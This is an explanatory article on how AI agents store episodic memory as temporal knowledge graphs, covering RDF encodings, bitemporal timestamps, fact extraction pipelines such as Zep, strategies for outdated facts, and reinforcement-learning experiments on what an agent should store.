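# Episodic memory stored as a knowledge graph in AI agents, and what it shows about their behaviour

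## What does it mean for an agent to remember its past as a graph?

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it over time, such as a care-home robot or a language-model assistant that reads its user's mail and books trips. Some agents have an episodic memory, which is a record of particular past events, including what happened, when and where. One way to store this record is as a knowledge graph, in which each remembered fact is a labelled link between two entities, such as a person and a room. People can read and search these links without going through the agent.

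*A Machine with Short-Term, Episodic, and Semantic Memory Systems* (2023), by Kim, Cochez and colleagues, gives the example of a care robot that reminds residents to take their pills. Suppose a nurse asks the robot on Wednesday whether a resident, Rosa, took her morning pills yesterday. To answer from memory, the robot needs a stored observation of Rosa taking pills, something that marks them as the morning pills, and a date to compare with "yesterday". Knowing that Rosa usually takes her pills at breakfast is not enough, because she could still have forgotten them yesterday.

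No robot can store everything it sees, and Kim and colleagues let theirs use general knowledge when it no longer has the specific memory. In their example, the robot answers, "You left your pills in the cabinet". This sounds like something the robot saw, but its only basis is that pills are usually in cabinets. Rosa can't tell this from the answer, but someone with access to the graph can look for a dated fact that supports it and see that there is none.

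Even then, besides what the robot had stored, the nurse may want to know which facts it retrieved when she asked and what caused it to answer as it did. A readable graph is strong evidence of what was in the memory, but weaker evidence of what the robot retrieved, and weaker still of what caused its answer.

### Why an agent needs a memory

An environment is partially observable when the agent's current observation leaves out something that matters for its choice. At nine o'clock the robot sees an empty pill cup beside Rosa's bed. It would see the same thing whether Rosa swallowed the pills or tipped them into the sink. A rule that uses only the current view must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. The robot can tell the two cases apart only if it has kept information from earlier.

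Kim, François-Lavet and Cochez (2024), in *Temporal Knowledge-Graph Memory in a Partially Observable Environment*, built a simulated world around this difficulty. It has 49 rooms in a seven-by-seven grid, 18 objects that stay put, 18 that move, and inner walls that open and close on fixed schedules. At each step the agent sees only the room it is in, which gives it five or six facts, and it has to name the room where some object currently is. The upper bound on the number of possible states is above 6.6 × 10³³, too many for exact planning, so the agent has to work from its own past observations, some of which are out of date.

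The nurse asks about yesterday, so the robot would need a record of the past even if it could see the whole building today. The simulator's questions are about where things are now, and old sightings matter only as clues to the present. A memory that keeps only the latest value can therefore do well in the simulator but be useless to the nurse.

### Episodic, semantic and procedural memory

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972. Renoult and Rugg quote his original definition in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*: episodic memory "receives and stores information about temporally dated episodes or events", along with the relations of time and place among them. Tulving first defined semantic memory as the organised knowledge a person needs to use language, and later widened it to knowledge of the world. In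 the 1972 account, semantic memory keeps no record of how its contents were acquired. Remembering a trip to Paris uses episodic memory, while knowing that Paris is the capital of France uses semantic memory. Tulving described the two as "parallel and partially overlapping", and most recollection draws on both.

Procedural memory is memory of how to do something, such as ride a bicycle. In a 1983 book, Tulving contrasted it with episodic and semantic memory, whose contents are propositional, meaning that people can express them and they are true or false. This makes a graph a plausible way to store both kinds of memory. "Rosa took her pills on Tuesday" is true or false, and a designer can write it down as a fact. A robot's skill at gripping a wet cup can't be written down this way and usually stays in the numerical settings of its control network.

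The border between episodic and semantic memory is less clear than the Paris example suggests. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied and mitigated*, points out that a person can know which city they were born in without recalling any episode. By that standard, "Rosa is allergic to penicillin" is semantic, although it concerns one individual. Kim and colleagues use a narrower definition in their 2023 agent, whose semantic memory holds only facts about kinds of things, so "Bob's laptop" is stored as "laptop". Anyone reading an agent's "semantic memory" first needs to know which of these conventions its designers followed.

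Whether a machine can have episodic memory depends on how strictly the term is defined. Research on animals uses a modest, functional definition, in which a memory is episodic if it combines *what* happened, *where* and *when*. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reviews the best-known evidence, which comes from scrub-jays. These birds hide both insect larvae, which rot, and nuts, which keep. The jays searched in ways that depended on which food they had hidden, where, and how long ago. This work led to three criteria: the animal must recall the what, where and when (content), hold them together as one representation (structure), and be able to use them in ways that were not fixed when the memory formed (flexibility). Most studies of other species test only content.

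The criteria apply fairly well to agents. A robot could store "Rosa took pills", "Rosa was in the dining room" and "it was eight o'clock" as separate facts, yet be unable to tell whether they belong to the same event. If it only ticked a box marked "pills done" each morning, it could tell the nurse that Rosa had taken her pills, but not who else was in the room.

The standard objection is that real episodic memory requires conscious re-experiencing. Tulving came to treat this as central, and *Toward a Theory of Episodic Memory* (Wheeler, Stuss and Tulving, 1997) describes it as mental travel back in time. Davies and Clayton speak only of "episodic-like" memory in animals because behaviour can show that an animal remembers what happened, where and when, but leaves open whether it re-experiences the event. DeChant accepts the functional reading for AI agents, which is enough to answer the nurse's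 question.

### Triples, qualifiers and time

A triple is one fact made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Rosa, took, morning pills). A set of triples is a graph in which the subjects and objects are nodes and each relation is a labelled arrow from one node to another. This is the data model of the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) gives the example of Bob, who is interested in the *Mona Lisa*, which was created by Leonardo da Vinci. A query for people interested in Leonardo's paintings finds Bob even though no single triple connects him to Leonardo, because the *Mona Lisa* is the object of one triple and the subject of the other.

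Scholars still disagree about what counts as a knowledge graph. In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define it broadly as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with entities as nodes and relations as edges.

Plain triples are a poor fit for episodic memory, for a reason that follows from the definition. A set contains each member once. If Rosa takes her morning pills on Monday and again on Tuesday, the triple (Rosa, took, morning pills) is the same both times, and the graph ends up with one fact where there were two events. The remedy is a qualifier, which is extra data attached to a triple, such as its date, its source or the number of times the agent has recalled it. With qualifiers, a small part of the robot's memory might look like this:

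| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | took | morning pills | Monday 08:05, dining room, seen by robot |
| Rosa | took | morning pills | Tuesday 08:12, bedroom, seen by robot |
| Rosa | took | evening pills | Tuesday 19:30, bedroom, reported by nurse |
| morning pills | include | blood-pressure tablet | from care plan |
| pills | are usually in | cabinet | observed 14 times |

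The dated facts are episodic and the undated ones are semantic. A program can now answer the nurse's question directly from the graph, with a time and a place. It can also derive answers that nobody stored. For example, to find the days on which Rosa took a blood-pressure tablet, it follows the links from Rosa to the morning pills and from the pills to the tablet, and returns Monday and Tuesday.

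The robot's graph has no entry for Rosa taking her pills on Wednesday. She may have skipped them, or the robot may have been charging in the corridor when she took them. Hogan and colleagues explain that a graph represents incomplete information by leaving out the edge, so a gap in the record looks the same whether nothing happened or nobody saw it. A nurse deciding whether to give a second dose needs to know which it was.

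A temporal knowledge graph is a knowledge graph whose facts have timestamps. *A Survey on Temporal Knowledge Graph* (2024) gives the usual formal definition, G = (E, R, T, F), where E is a set of entities, R a set of relations, T a set of timestamps, and F a set of facts drawn from E × R × E × T. Each fact is a quadruple (h, r, t, τ) of head entity, relation, tail entity, and time. One of the survey's examples is (Barack Obama, make statement, Iran, 2014-6-19).

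Agent designers use the extra slot more freely. In the 2023 agent, an episodic quadruple ends with a time, as in (Bob's laptop, AtLocation, desk, 42). A semantic quadruple ends with a strength, which counts how often the agent chose to store that fact, as in (laptop, AtLocation, desk, 3). In the 49-room world, Kim and colleagues attach three qualifiers to every fact: when the agent added it, when the agent last accessed it, and how many times the agent has recalled it. The graph therefore records how the agent has used its memory as well as the history of the rooms.

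### The other places a past can sit

Most agents in use store their past somewhere other than a graph, or in several places at once. These storage methods differ in what a person can do with them.

| Where the past sits | Can a person read it? | Can a person query it? | Can a person edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Only by prompting the model | With difficulty, and with side effects |
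| Latent state | Not directly | Only with special tools | Not in any simple way |
| Context window | Yes | By text search, or by asking the model | Yes, before the next step |
| Plain text log | Yes | By keyword, and by date if entries carry one | Yes, line by line |
| Vector store | The attached text, but not the vectors | By similarity of meaning | Yes, entry by entry |
| Temporal knowledge graph | Yes | By entity, relation and date | Yes, fact by fact |

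A neural network's weights are the numbers it learns during training. They hold a great deal of general knowledge, but an agent's experiences mostly come after training, and adding them to the weights is awkward. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes such updates as resource-intensive to revise, often tied to one model, and liable to damage the model's other knowledge. Deleting information is also difficult. DeChant notes that information that engineers thought they had removed from weights has sometimes turned out to be recoverable.

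Latent state is information held in a network's activations or vectors, which people cannot read directly. A recurrent network, for instance, compresses everything it has seen into a list of numbers that it carries from step to step. A language model's cache of intermediate results is also latent state, even when the text that produced it is plain English.

The term "episodic memory" causes confusion because it has more than one meaning. *A Proposal for Intelligent Agents with Episodic Memory* (Murphy, Vacaro and colleagues, 2020) observes that in deep reinforcement learning, where networks learn by trial and reward, the term often means a store of saved hidden states. The agent can resume from a saved state, but nobody can decode that state to find out what happened. Two systems can therefore both be described as having episodic memory when only one keeps a record of its past that a nurse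 could consult.

The context window is the text a language model uses to produce its next output. People can read it, and whoever runs the agent can change it, but its size is limited. DeChant gives three reasons to doubt that an agent could keep its entire history there. Reprocessing everything at each step is wasteful, decades of operation would overflow even very long windows, and the models of the time performed worse as their inputs grew. The last reason depends on the model and may stop applying, but the first two seem more likely to last.

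A vector store, which is one kind of external store, converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A person can read the passages, but it is harder to see why one ranked above another, because the ranking depends on distances between embeddings. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also finds that vector stores perform poorly at structured reasoning.

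Anyone can open and read a plain text log, so readability is a poor argument for graphs in particular. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, praises explicit external memory as "symbolic, addressable, and transparent", but a well-kept log has much the same virtues. The survey also claims that such memory ensures that people can trace an agent's decisions back to particular memory units, which is too strong. An open store shows which memories the agent could have used, but we need further evidence to establish which ones it retrieved and whether they affected the decision.

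The graph adds structure. Suppose the log refers to the same woman as "Rosa", "Mrs Alvarez" and "the lady in room 12". To list every morning she missed her pills, a reader has to go through the whole log and work out each time who is meant. Whoever or whatever builds the graph does that work in advance, using one node for Rosa, one relation for taking pills, and a fixed place for the date, so the search is mechanical. But the sorting happens only once, at the moment of writing, and it loses detail. "She took them, but only after an argument" may be stored as (Rosa, took, morning pills), with no record of the argument.

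Yang and colleagues propose a broader view, in which every memory is a kind of graph. A log is a chain of entries, and a vector store is a graph in which every item is linked to every other, with a weight for similarity. This is reasonable as mathematics, but it blurs the distinction that matters to someone reading the memory, because a person learns far more from a link that means "took" than from one that means "0.83 similar".

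### From cognitive architectures to language-model agents

Cognitive architectures, which are computer models of the whole mind, had separate memory systems long before any of these agents. The best known are ACT-R and Soar. Kim, Cochez and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine With Human-Like Memory Systems*, count both among the work most closely related to their own, but complain that they emphasise theory and lack computational experiments. That seems harsh, since people have run both as working software for decades.

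Deep learning researchers instead built networks that wrote vectors to an external memory, such as the Neural Turing Machine (2014) and the Differentiable Neural Computer (2016). Murphy and colleagues at HP Labs wanted something in between, a memory that logs when each object enters or leaves the agent's picture of its surroundings and from which a generative network can reconstruct the scene, but they had only parts of it working. Roboticists needed to know what their machines had been doing, so they developed ways to store a robot's past actions and use them for summaries, question answering and planning.

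Graphs entered agent research partly through text adventure games. In platforms such as TextWorld and Jericho, a program can extract an evolving set of facts about the game world (the lamp is in the cellar, the door is locked) and use them to choose its moves. The 2022 agent combined this approach with Tulving's categories. It stored what it saw as readable quadruples and used hand-written rules to decide what to forget and which memory to answer from. Its 2023 successor learned one decision through reinforcement learning: whether to discard each new observation or store it as episodic or semantic. In the current version of the 49-room study, revised in February 2026, the simulated world is itself a knowledge graph, so researchers can compare the agent's memory with the truth fact by fact.

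Language-model agents brought the idea to a much larger public, though the early ones mostly used prose. DeChant singles out a virtual town of such agents, which recorded what they did in ordinary sentences and consulted these records later to make plans. Yang and colleagues now call graph-based memory "the frontier for 2025–2026 research" and survey temporal graphs, hierarchies and several kinds of hybrid. Threader, the system in *Beyond Memory Construction*, also keeps its memory outside the model and open to inspection, but it stores the raw dialogue, split into segments by topic, instead of a graph because its designers want to keep the original evidence intact.

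## How are experiences turned into a graph of dated facts?

The agent in the 49-room world receives its observations as triples, which are easy to add to a graph. A household robot receives sound and video, and an office assistant receives messages, so their designers need software to turn these into dated facts. Most recent systems use a language model for the bulk of this conversion.

Suppose that on Tuesday at 10:15 Nicole tells her assistant that she has moved the laptop to the kitchen. The move and the telling are separate events, and the assistant knows only when the second happened. If it stores them as one event, it will later give wrong answers about when the laptop moved.

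In *Zep*, Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) describe a commercial memory service that builds a temporal knowledge graph from conversations like this one. They publish their prompts, so we can follow Nicole's message through most of the steps.

### Cutting the stream into events

Zep takes the simplest approach and treats each message as one unit, called an episode. It stores the raw text with the time of sending. The language model processes each message together with the four before it. If Nicole writes "I moved it" right after a message about the laptop, the model can work out what "it" is, but the model has to guess if the laptop last came up ten messages earlier.

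Other designers look for natural breaks. *ES-Mem* (2026) borrows from Event Segmentation Theory, a psychological account of how people divide continuous experience into events, and cuts a conversation where the topic or the speaker's intent changes. In *HiMem* (2026), an abrupt change of mood can also start a new episode. The prompt in *EnSIMem* (2026) requires every turn of the conversation to belong to exactly one episode and forbids a cut just because the speaker changes. This helps keep together exchanges such as "Where's the laptop?" and "Kitchen", in which neither line contains a fact on its own.

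Ocker, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Grounded Memory System For Smart Personal Assistants*, split video, which has no conversational turns, into short, overlapping windows of consecutive frames. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, describes each window and labels what is in it, such as person_1 or glass_1. The model reuses the labels where windows overlap, so a person who picks up a glass in one window keeps the same label in the next.

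### Extracting facts and matching names

Zep's pipeline first lists the entities in a message. The prompt tells the model to make the speaker the first node and not to create nodes for actions or dates. A second pass checks for entities that the model invented or missed. The model then writes facts that link pairs of entities, each with a short label in capitals and a fuller sentence. Nicole's message might yield (Nicole, MOVED, laptop) and (laptop, LOCATED_IN, kitchen).

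The model chooses these labels freely. If it writes LOCATED_IN on Tuesday and IS_AT on Friday, a query that follows one label misses facts stored under the other. *Personal Agents and Conversational Memory* (An and Gentile) instead gives the model a fixed ontology, a list of permitted types and relations, and has it write RDF directly. The ontology combines nine existing vocabularies but still needed new types for pets, clothing and preferences. When something falls outside the ontology, the model must assign it to the nearest type or drop it.

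The next step is to determine which mentions refer to the same thing. "The laptop" could be Nicole's or Bob's. Zep turns each new name into an embedding and looks for existing nodes with similar embeddings. It also runs a keyword search over names and summaries. A language model then compares the candidates with the conversation to determine whether the new node is a duplicate, and keeps the most complete name.

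If the model treats one laptop as two, the laptop's history is split and a search finds only part of it. Merging two laptops into one makes the graph show a single machine that jumps between rooms. A wrong merge is probably harder to repair, since someone has to go back to the original messages and work out which facts belonged to which laptop.

Zep also checks whether a new fact repeats an old one. It compares the new fact only with existing facts between the same two entities, which saves work and prevents the model from confusing Nicole's move with a similar move by Bob.

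### Dates and sources

A word like "yesterday" can only be turned into a date if the system has a record of when the speaker said it. Zep therefore gives the model the time of the message, and the model converts relative expressions into calendar dates. Under the prompt's rules for vague cases, a fact in the present tense gets the time of the message, a date with no time is set to midnight, and a year alone is set to midnight on 1 January. If nothing in the message dates the fact, the model leaves the date field empty.

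These rules keep the format uniform but make some dates look more precise than they are. If Nicole says she bought the laptop in 2024, the graph dates the purchase to midnight on January 1, 2024. A later reader would have to open the original message to tell whether she really bought it on New Year's Day.

The wording of the extracted fact also affects its date. If the model writes "the laptop is in the kitchen", the present-tense rule gives the fact a start time of Tuesday 10:15. If it writes "Nicole moved the laptop to the kitchen", the fact should have no date, because Nicole didn't say when she moved it. Both results are defensible, but a reader would be wrong to take 10:15 as the time of the move.

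This makes provenance, the recorded origin of a fact, especially useful. Zep keeps links in both directions between facts and the messages they came from. An and Gentile link each entity to its source message, but not each triple. They say that linking every triple would be more precise, but would need tools beyond the older RDF 1.1 standard and make extraction harder for the model. In their graph an action is an entity, so Nicole's move has its own source link, but a plain attribute such as the laptop's colour does not.

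### One event in four encodings

The simplest way to store Nicole's news is a dated quadruple, as in Kim, Cochez and colleagues' 2023 agent:

`(laptop, AtLocation, kitchen, Tuesday)`

This is enough to answer "Where was the laptop on Tuesday?", but it omits Nicole, and a reader has to know the designers' convention to tell whether "Tuesday" is when the laptop moved, when Nicole mentioned it, or when the system stored the fact. These times coincide in a simulator, where the agent sees everything for itself, but they differ once an agent learns things from other people.

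An RDF triple with qualifiers has room for more. For the 49-room world, Kim and colleagues use RDF-star, an extension of RDF in which a whole triple can be the subject of another triple:

`<< laptop at_location kitchen >> time_added 42`

Further lines hold the agent's other two qualifiers. The same researchers also tested an agent that stores triples without qualifiers. If its memory places the laptop in both the kitchen and the office, it has to pick one at random, whereas the agent with qualifiers can pick the more recent location. A designer could also add a line for the speaker.

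There is a catch, though, since a graph holds each triple only once. If Bob also reports on Friday that the laptop is in the kitchen, the triple has two speakers and two days, and the graph does not show that Nicole belongs with Tuesday. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) deals with this through an extra node, called a reifier, which can stand for one particular statement of the triple:

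`statement_1 reifies <<( laptop at_location kitchen )>>`
`statement_1 according_to Nicole`
`statement_1 said_on Tuesday`

Bob's report gets its own node, and so do Rosa's Monday and Tuesday pills, which would otherwise have the same problem. RDF 1.2 also lets the graph include the inner triple without asserting it, so the assistant can record Nicole's statement that the laptop was in the kitchen without recording it as true.

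The third encoding is Zep's graph edge, which has four timestamps. Two concern the world: when the fact began to hold and when it stopped. The other two concern the database: when the system added the fact and when it marked it as out of date. Suppose that on Friday at 09:00 Nicole writes, "I took the laptop to the office yesterday." The edges then look like this:

| Fact | True from | True until | Added | Marked out of date |
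|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop in kitchen | Tue 10:15 | Thu 00:00 | Tue 10:15 | Fri 09:00 |
| laptop in office | Thu 00:00 | – | Fri 09:00 | – |

Now suppose the assistant sent Bob to the kitchen for the laptop on Thursday evening. The first pair of dates shows that this was the wrong room. The second pair shows that the assistant had no way of knowing, because Nicole's news arrived on Friday. To reconstruct what the system held on Thursday, the reader has to ignore the "true until" date, which the system filled in only the next day. (The midnight in the table comes from Zep's date rule, so the graph is probably wrong about Thursday morning.)

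Database designers call this a bitemporal model. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) traces it to a 1985 taxonomy by Snodgrass and Ahn and notes that the SQL standard adopted it in 2011. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents*, Niksarli and Baheti (2026) show why it matters with the example of a user who tells the agent in January that they take no medication, then mentions a new prescription in March, so that asking what was true in January is a different question from asking what is true now.

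Zep's edge between the laptop and the kitchen does not record Nicole as the source. A reader can find out who said it by following the link to the original message, but would have to judge from its wording how sure she was.

The fourth encoding puts the speaker at the centre. Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier (2022), in *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs*, illustrate it with another remark by someone called Nicole, "I like reading 1984". The claim is the triple (Nicole, reads, 1984). It links to a mention, which is the particular occasion when somebody said it, and the mention carries the speaker's perspective, in this case a positive sentiment. Nicole's laptop message would look roughly like this:

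| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Claim | (laptop, located in, kitchen) |
| Mention | Nicole's message, Tuesday 10:15 |
| Speaker | Nicole |
| Certainty | certain |
| Polarity | positive (she affirms it) |
| Sentiment | neutral |

If Bob says "I don't think it's in the kitchen", the same claim gets a second mention, with Bob as speaker, negative polarity and lower certainty. A reader can see at once who agrees and who doesn't. However, the dates are those of the conversation, so this encoding has no obvious place to record when the laptop arrived in the kitchen or left it.

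| Question | Dated quadruple | RDF triple with qualifiers | Edge with four timestamps | Claim with speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the laptop, on the latest report? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but claims may conflict |
| Who said so? | No | If the designer adds it | In the source message | Yes |
| When was it there? | Only if the date means this | If the designer adds it | Yes, as far as the speaker gave dates | Not from the claim |
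| What had the assistant learned by Thursday? | Only if the date means this | Yes, if old facts remain | Yes | Yes, from the dates of mentions |
| How sure was the speaker? | No | If the designer adds it | Only from the message text | Yes |

A designer could combine the last two encodings, and this seems worth the extra work for a care robot. A nurse may need to know both when Rosa took her pills and whether the robot saw her take them or was told by someone else.

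### Events with several participants

All four encodings can record that the laptop is in the kitchen, but none has a natural place to record who moved it. A move involves a person, an object, a destination, a time and often a starting point, while a triple links only two things. W3C acknowledges that RDF can express relations among more than two entities only indirectly.

Splitting the event into several triples doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Nicole moves the laptop to the kitchen and Bob later moves it to the office. The graph might then contain these facts:

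- (Nicole, moved, laptop)
- (laptop, moved to, kitchen)
- (Bob, moved, laptop)
- (laptop, moved to, office)

The same four triples would result if Nicole had taken the laptop to the office and Bob had taken it to the kitchen. Dates could separate the two moves, but Nicole never gave any.

The usual solution is to make the event itself a node and link each participant to it by role:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
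|---|---|---|
| move_1 | type | moving |
| move_1 | actor | Nicole |
| move_1 | thing moved | laptop |
| move_1 | destination | kitchen |
| telling_1 | speaker | Nicole |
| telling_1 | time | Tuesday 10:15 |
| telling_1 | reports | move_1 |

Bob's move becomes move_2, so the two moves can't get mixed up. The graph now also separates the move from the telling. It dates the telling to Tuesday and leaves the move without a time, because the assistant knows when it was told but not when the move happened. This comes closer to meeting Davies and Clayton's structure criterion for episodic-like memory.

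The Simple Event Model, an RDF vocabulary from 2011, gives each event its own identifier and links it to actors, places and times. An and Gentile use more than 20 ready-made action types, including buying, travelling and repairing, from Schema.org, a widely used web vocabulary. Ocker and colleagues' video memory represents actions as nodes linked to the images in which they occur.

Event nodes make some simple questions harder to answer. To find the laptop, a program has to collect every event that moved it, find the latest, and read its destination. Zep avoids this by excluding action nodes. Its model can extract the same fact for several pairs of entities, so the sentence "Nicole moved the laptop to the kitchen" may be stored on both the Nicole–laptop edge and the laptop–kitchen edge. A person or a language model can understand the whole event from the sentence, but a graph query can't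 select the mover by role.

### The Amsterdam architecture

Researchers at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam have built a system around claims and their sources, which they use in a conversational robot called Leolani. The system's components communicate through an event bus, a shared queue where each component posts its results for others to pick up. *A Modular Architecture for Creating Multimodal Agents* (Baier, Baez Santamaria and Vossen, 2022) describes how the system processes a spoken sentence. The microphone posts audio, one component marks it as human speech, and another posts a transcript. Other components find names in the transcript, match them to known people and things, and extract triples, which go into what the researchers call an episodic Knowledge Graph, or eKG.

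When the software can't tell who a speaker means, the robot can ask "Which waiter?", which a program processing old transcripts can't do. *A modular architecture for creating multimodal embodied agents* (Baier, Báez Santamaría and Vossen, 2025) presents a later version in which designers can also define intents, or goals that steer the interaction. The eKG is this version's long-term memory and connects one conversation with the next.

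*EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021) sets out the storage format, which keeps raw recordings separate from interpretations of them. Each interaction is stored as a scenario, with audio, video and text in separate files on a shared timeline. An annotation points to a segment of a file, such as a box in a video frame or a few words in a transcript. It records what the segment means, which program or person decided this, and when. If a face in the video and a name in the transcript have the same identifier in the graph, they refer to the same person.

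This separation allows the robot to revise its interpretation of past events. In one of the researchers' examples, the camera picks up an unfamiliar face, which the software stores as an unknown person. It then recognises a second face as Carl's, and Carl asks, "Do you know my daughter Carla?" The system creates an identity for Carla and can now link the first face to her. The original video segment stays unchanged, so someone who doubts the new interpretation can check the image.

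In another example, Carl can't find a pillbox, and the robot Leolani sees it under the table. The graph records, for the same moment, that Carl doesn't know where the pillbox is and that Leolani sees it. A query for the pillbox's location returns an answer attributed to Leolani. Sensors count as sources, as people do, but claims from a camera have only a certainty value and no sentiment.

The eKG keeps conflicting claims side by side, such as Nicole's and Bob's about the laptop, and the 2022 version never deletes anything. When a new claim arrives, a component runs prewritten queries for conflicts, gaps and uncertainties, and the robot may ask a question to try to settle one of them. The Carla and pillbox scenarios are worked examples of what the format can hold, and do not measure how often the software would identify the right person.

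### What to do with outdated facts

When Nicole reports that the laptop is now in the office, the system has to handle the earlier fact that it was in the kitchen. If the system overwrites that fact, the graph will contain only the new location, and anyone who later asks why the assistant sent Bob to the kitchen won't find the reason there.

Overwriting is still common. In Mem0, a popular memory system, a language model chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing (*GASim*, 2026). According to *Supersede* (2026), assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all use background processes to consolidate and rewrite what they store about a user. OpenAI reports 75.1% success on its own test of updating outdated context, up from 9.4% in 2024, but about a quarter of the updates in the test still fail. If a system doesn't keep earlier versions, nobody can check later which updates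 failed.

Rewriting can also lose information quickly. *AMBER* (2026) examines agents that keep notes while browsing the web. When an agent rewrote its notes at each step, the notes still contained the website's feedback after two steps in 25.6% of runs, and after five steps in 0.8%. The loss affected behaviour too. After a website rejected an invalid action, the agent that rewrote its notes repeated the action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for AMBER, which only adds to its notes.

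Appending means adding the new fact and keeping the old one unchanged. The Amsterdam graph does this, and so does APEX-MEM, which *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes as an append-only store that, when queried, works out what has changed. A later reader gets everything the system recorded but has to judge which facts are current, which is easy with two reports about a laptop and much harder with two hundred.

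Invalidating is a compromise that keeps the old fact but gives it an end date. In Zep, a language model compares each new fact with related older ones. If two contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep always sets the older one to end when the new one begins. This works for Nicole's trip to the office, but if Bob wrongly says on Saturday that the laptop is in the bedroom, Zep gives the correct fact an end date. But both facts stay in the graph, so a person can still spot the error and reverse it.

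It is hard to decide whether a new fact replaces an old one. For example, "Nicole is in Paris" doesn't replace "Nicole lives in London". Databases can keep old records and mark them as superseded, but *MoM* (2026) explains why this method doesn't transfer neatly to agents. A database has fixed keys that show which records concern the same thing, whereas an agent has to extract its keys from ordinary language. The language model that writes the updates also makes mistakes, and the model that reads them can take in only a limited amount.

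*TASK Memory* (2026) reports that when the system retired old memories solely because a new one had a matching address, the key it uses to look them up, it wrongly retired 47% of the memories in a collection about a single subject. Adding a language model as a judge raised the share of revised facts answered correctly from 33% to 79% with one small model, Qwen3-8B. With another, Llama-3.1-8B, the same method removed every outdated answer but lowered accuracy from 70% to 59%.

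*MEMOIR* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which considers replacing a memory only if its text is very similar to another's and a separate check finds signs of a conflict. A language model then judges the pair under three different prompts, and at least two of the verdicts must favour replacement. The replacement can be undone if a later question shows that both statements were true under different conditions.

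Some systems let facts fade with age instead. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (Roynard, 2026) criticises a database that gives general facts a half-life of 69 days. A fact doesn't become less true because nobody has looked it up for two months. Roynard would keep such facts until better evidence replaces them, and let only the agent's memories of particular experiences fade. This distinction is sensible, but it would let the care robot's memory of whether Rosa took her pills on a particular Tuesday fade, and the nurse may ask about that months later.

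Keeping old versions of facts can make it harder for an agent to answer correctly. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared a memory with versioned, bitemporal edges to one that wrote the history as ordinary prose. With the first, 72 of 81 answers were correct, and with the second, 79 were. The structured memory did worse because it showed superseded values to the answering model. Niksarli and Baheti had a similar problem when they searched their full history, because old versions crowded out the answer. On eight questions about time, these searches found the answer three times, while searches of current facts found it five times. Eight questions are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the researchers could see the cause in the search results.

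Their store also shows how easily a design can confuse the two kinds of time. When the user's medication changes, the system closes the old version's database dates but leaves its real-world dates open. The store keeps the full history, but a search for what was true in April can return both "no medication" and the new prescription unless the reader knows to set a database date as well.

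## How does an agent answer, explore and forget using such a memory?

If an agent's graph of dated facts puts Sarah in two different rooms, the agent needs a rule for which one to report. Once the graph is full, it also needs a rule for what to delete. Kim and colleagues have studied these choices since 2022 in a series of simulated worlds called the Room. The simulator gives the agent every observation as a correct fact, with one name for each person and object, so the extraction problems of real conversations don't arise. A wrong answer must therefore come from what the agent saw, which facts it kept or how it chose among those facts.

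### Learning what to store

The 2023 world is a single room in which 64 people move their own belongings, each following a fixed routine. The room has 16 kinds of object and 28 places to put them. Half the time a person puts an object in its usual place, such as a bowl in a cupboard, and otherwise in an odd one, such as a wardrobe. At each of 128 steps, the agent sees where one person has put one object and then answers a question such as "Where is Bob's laptop?" It earns a point for each correct answer.

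Kim and colleagues gave this agent three graphs. The short-term graph holds only the latest observation. The agent can forget it, move it to the episodic graph, or move it to the semantic graph, where it adds one to the count for a general fact. The agent follows fixed rules for everything else. When the episodic graph is full, the agent deletes its oldest fact, and when the semantic graph is full, it deletes the fact with the lowest count.

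To answer a question, the agent first searches the episodic graph. Suppose someone asks at step 44 where Bob's laptop is, and the graph records it on the desk at step 42 and on the cupboard at step 43. The agent answers with the cupboard because that fact is newer. If the episodic graph has no record of Bob's laptop, the agent searches the semantic graph and answers with the place that has the highest count for laptops in general.

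The agent learns the storage choice through deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates how many points each possible action will lead to. Storing a fact pays off only if a later question concerns it, so the estimate has to look ahead. During training, the network adjusts its estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a when the memory is in state s, towards this target:

`r + γ max Q(s′, a′)`

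Here r is the point the agent has just earned or missed, s′ is the next state of the memory, and γ is the discount factor applied to later points. Kim and colleagues got the best results with γ = 0.65, which makes a point earned five steps from now worth about 12% of a point earned immediately.

They ran each agent five times at several memory capacities, with the space split equally where an agent had both kinds of long-term memory. The average test scores, out of 128, were:

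| Capacity | Episodic only | Semantic only | Both, random storage | Both, learned, started empty | Both, learned, semantic pre-filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35.0 | 61.6 | 39.4 | 60.4 | 59.2 |
| 16 | 56.8 | 84.2 | 54.6 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| 32 | 90.6 | 91.6 | 76.0 | 109.1 | 116.5 |
| 64 | 128.0 | 92.2 | 82.6 | 117.9 | 123.8 |

At capacity 32, the main case in the paper, both learning agents clearly beat the others, but their advantage depends on how scarce memory is. With room for 8 memories, an agent that stores only general facts does about as well. With room for 64, an agent that stores only episodes answers every question, probably because it sees the 64 people in a fixed order, so 64 memories cover everyone's latest move. With that much storage, an agent in this world doesn't need general knowledge.

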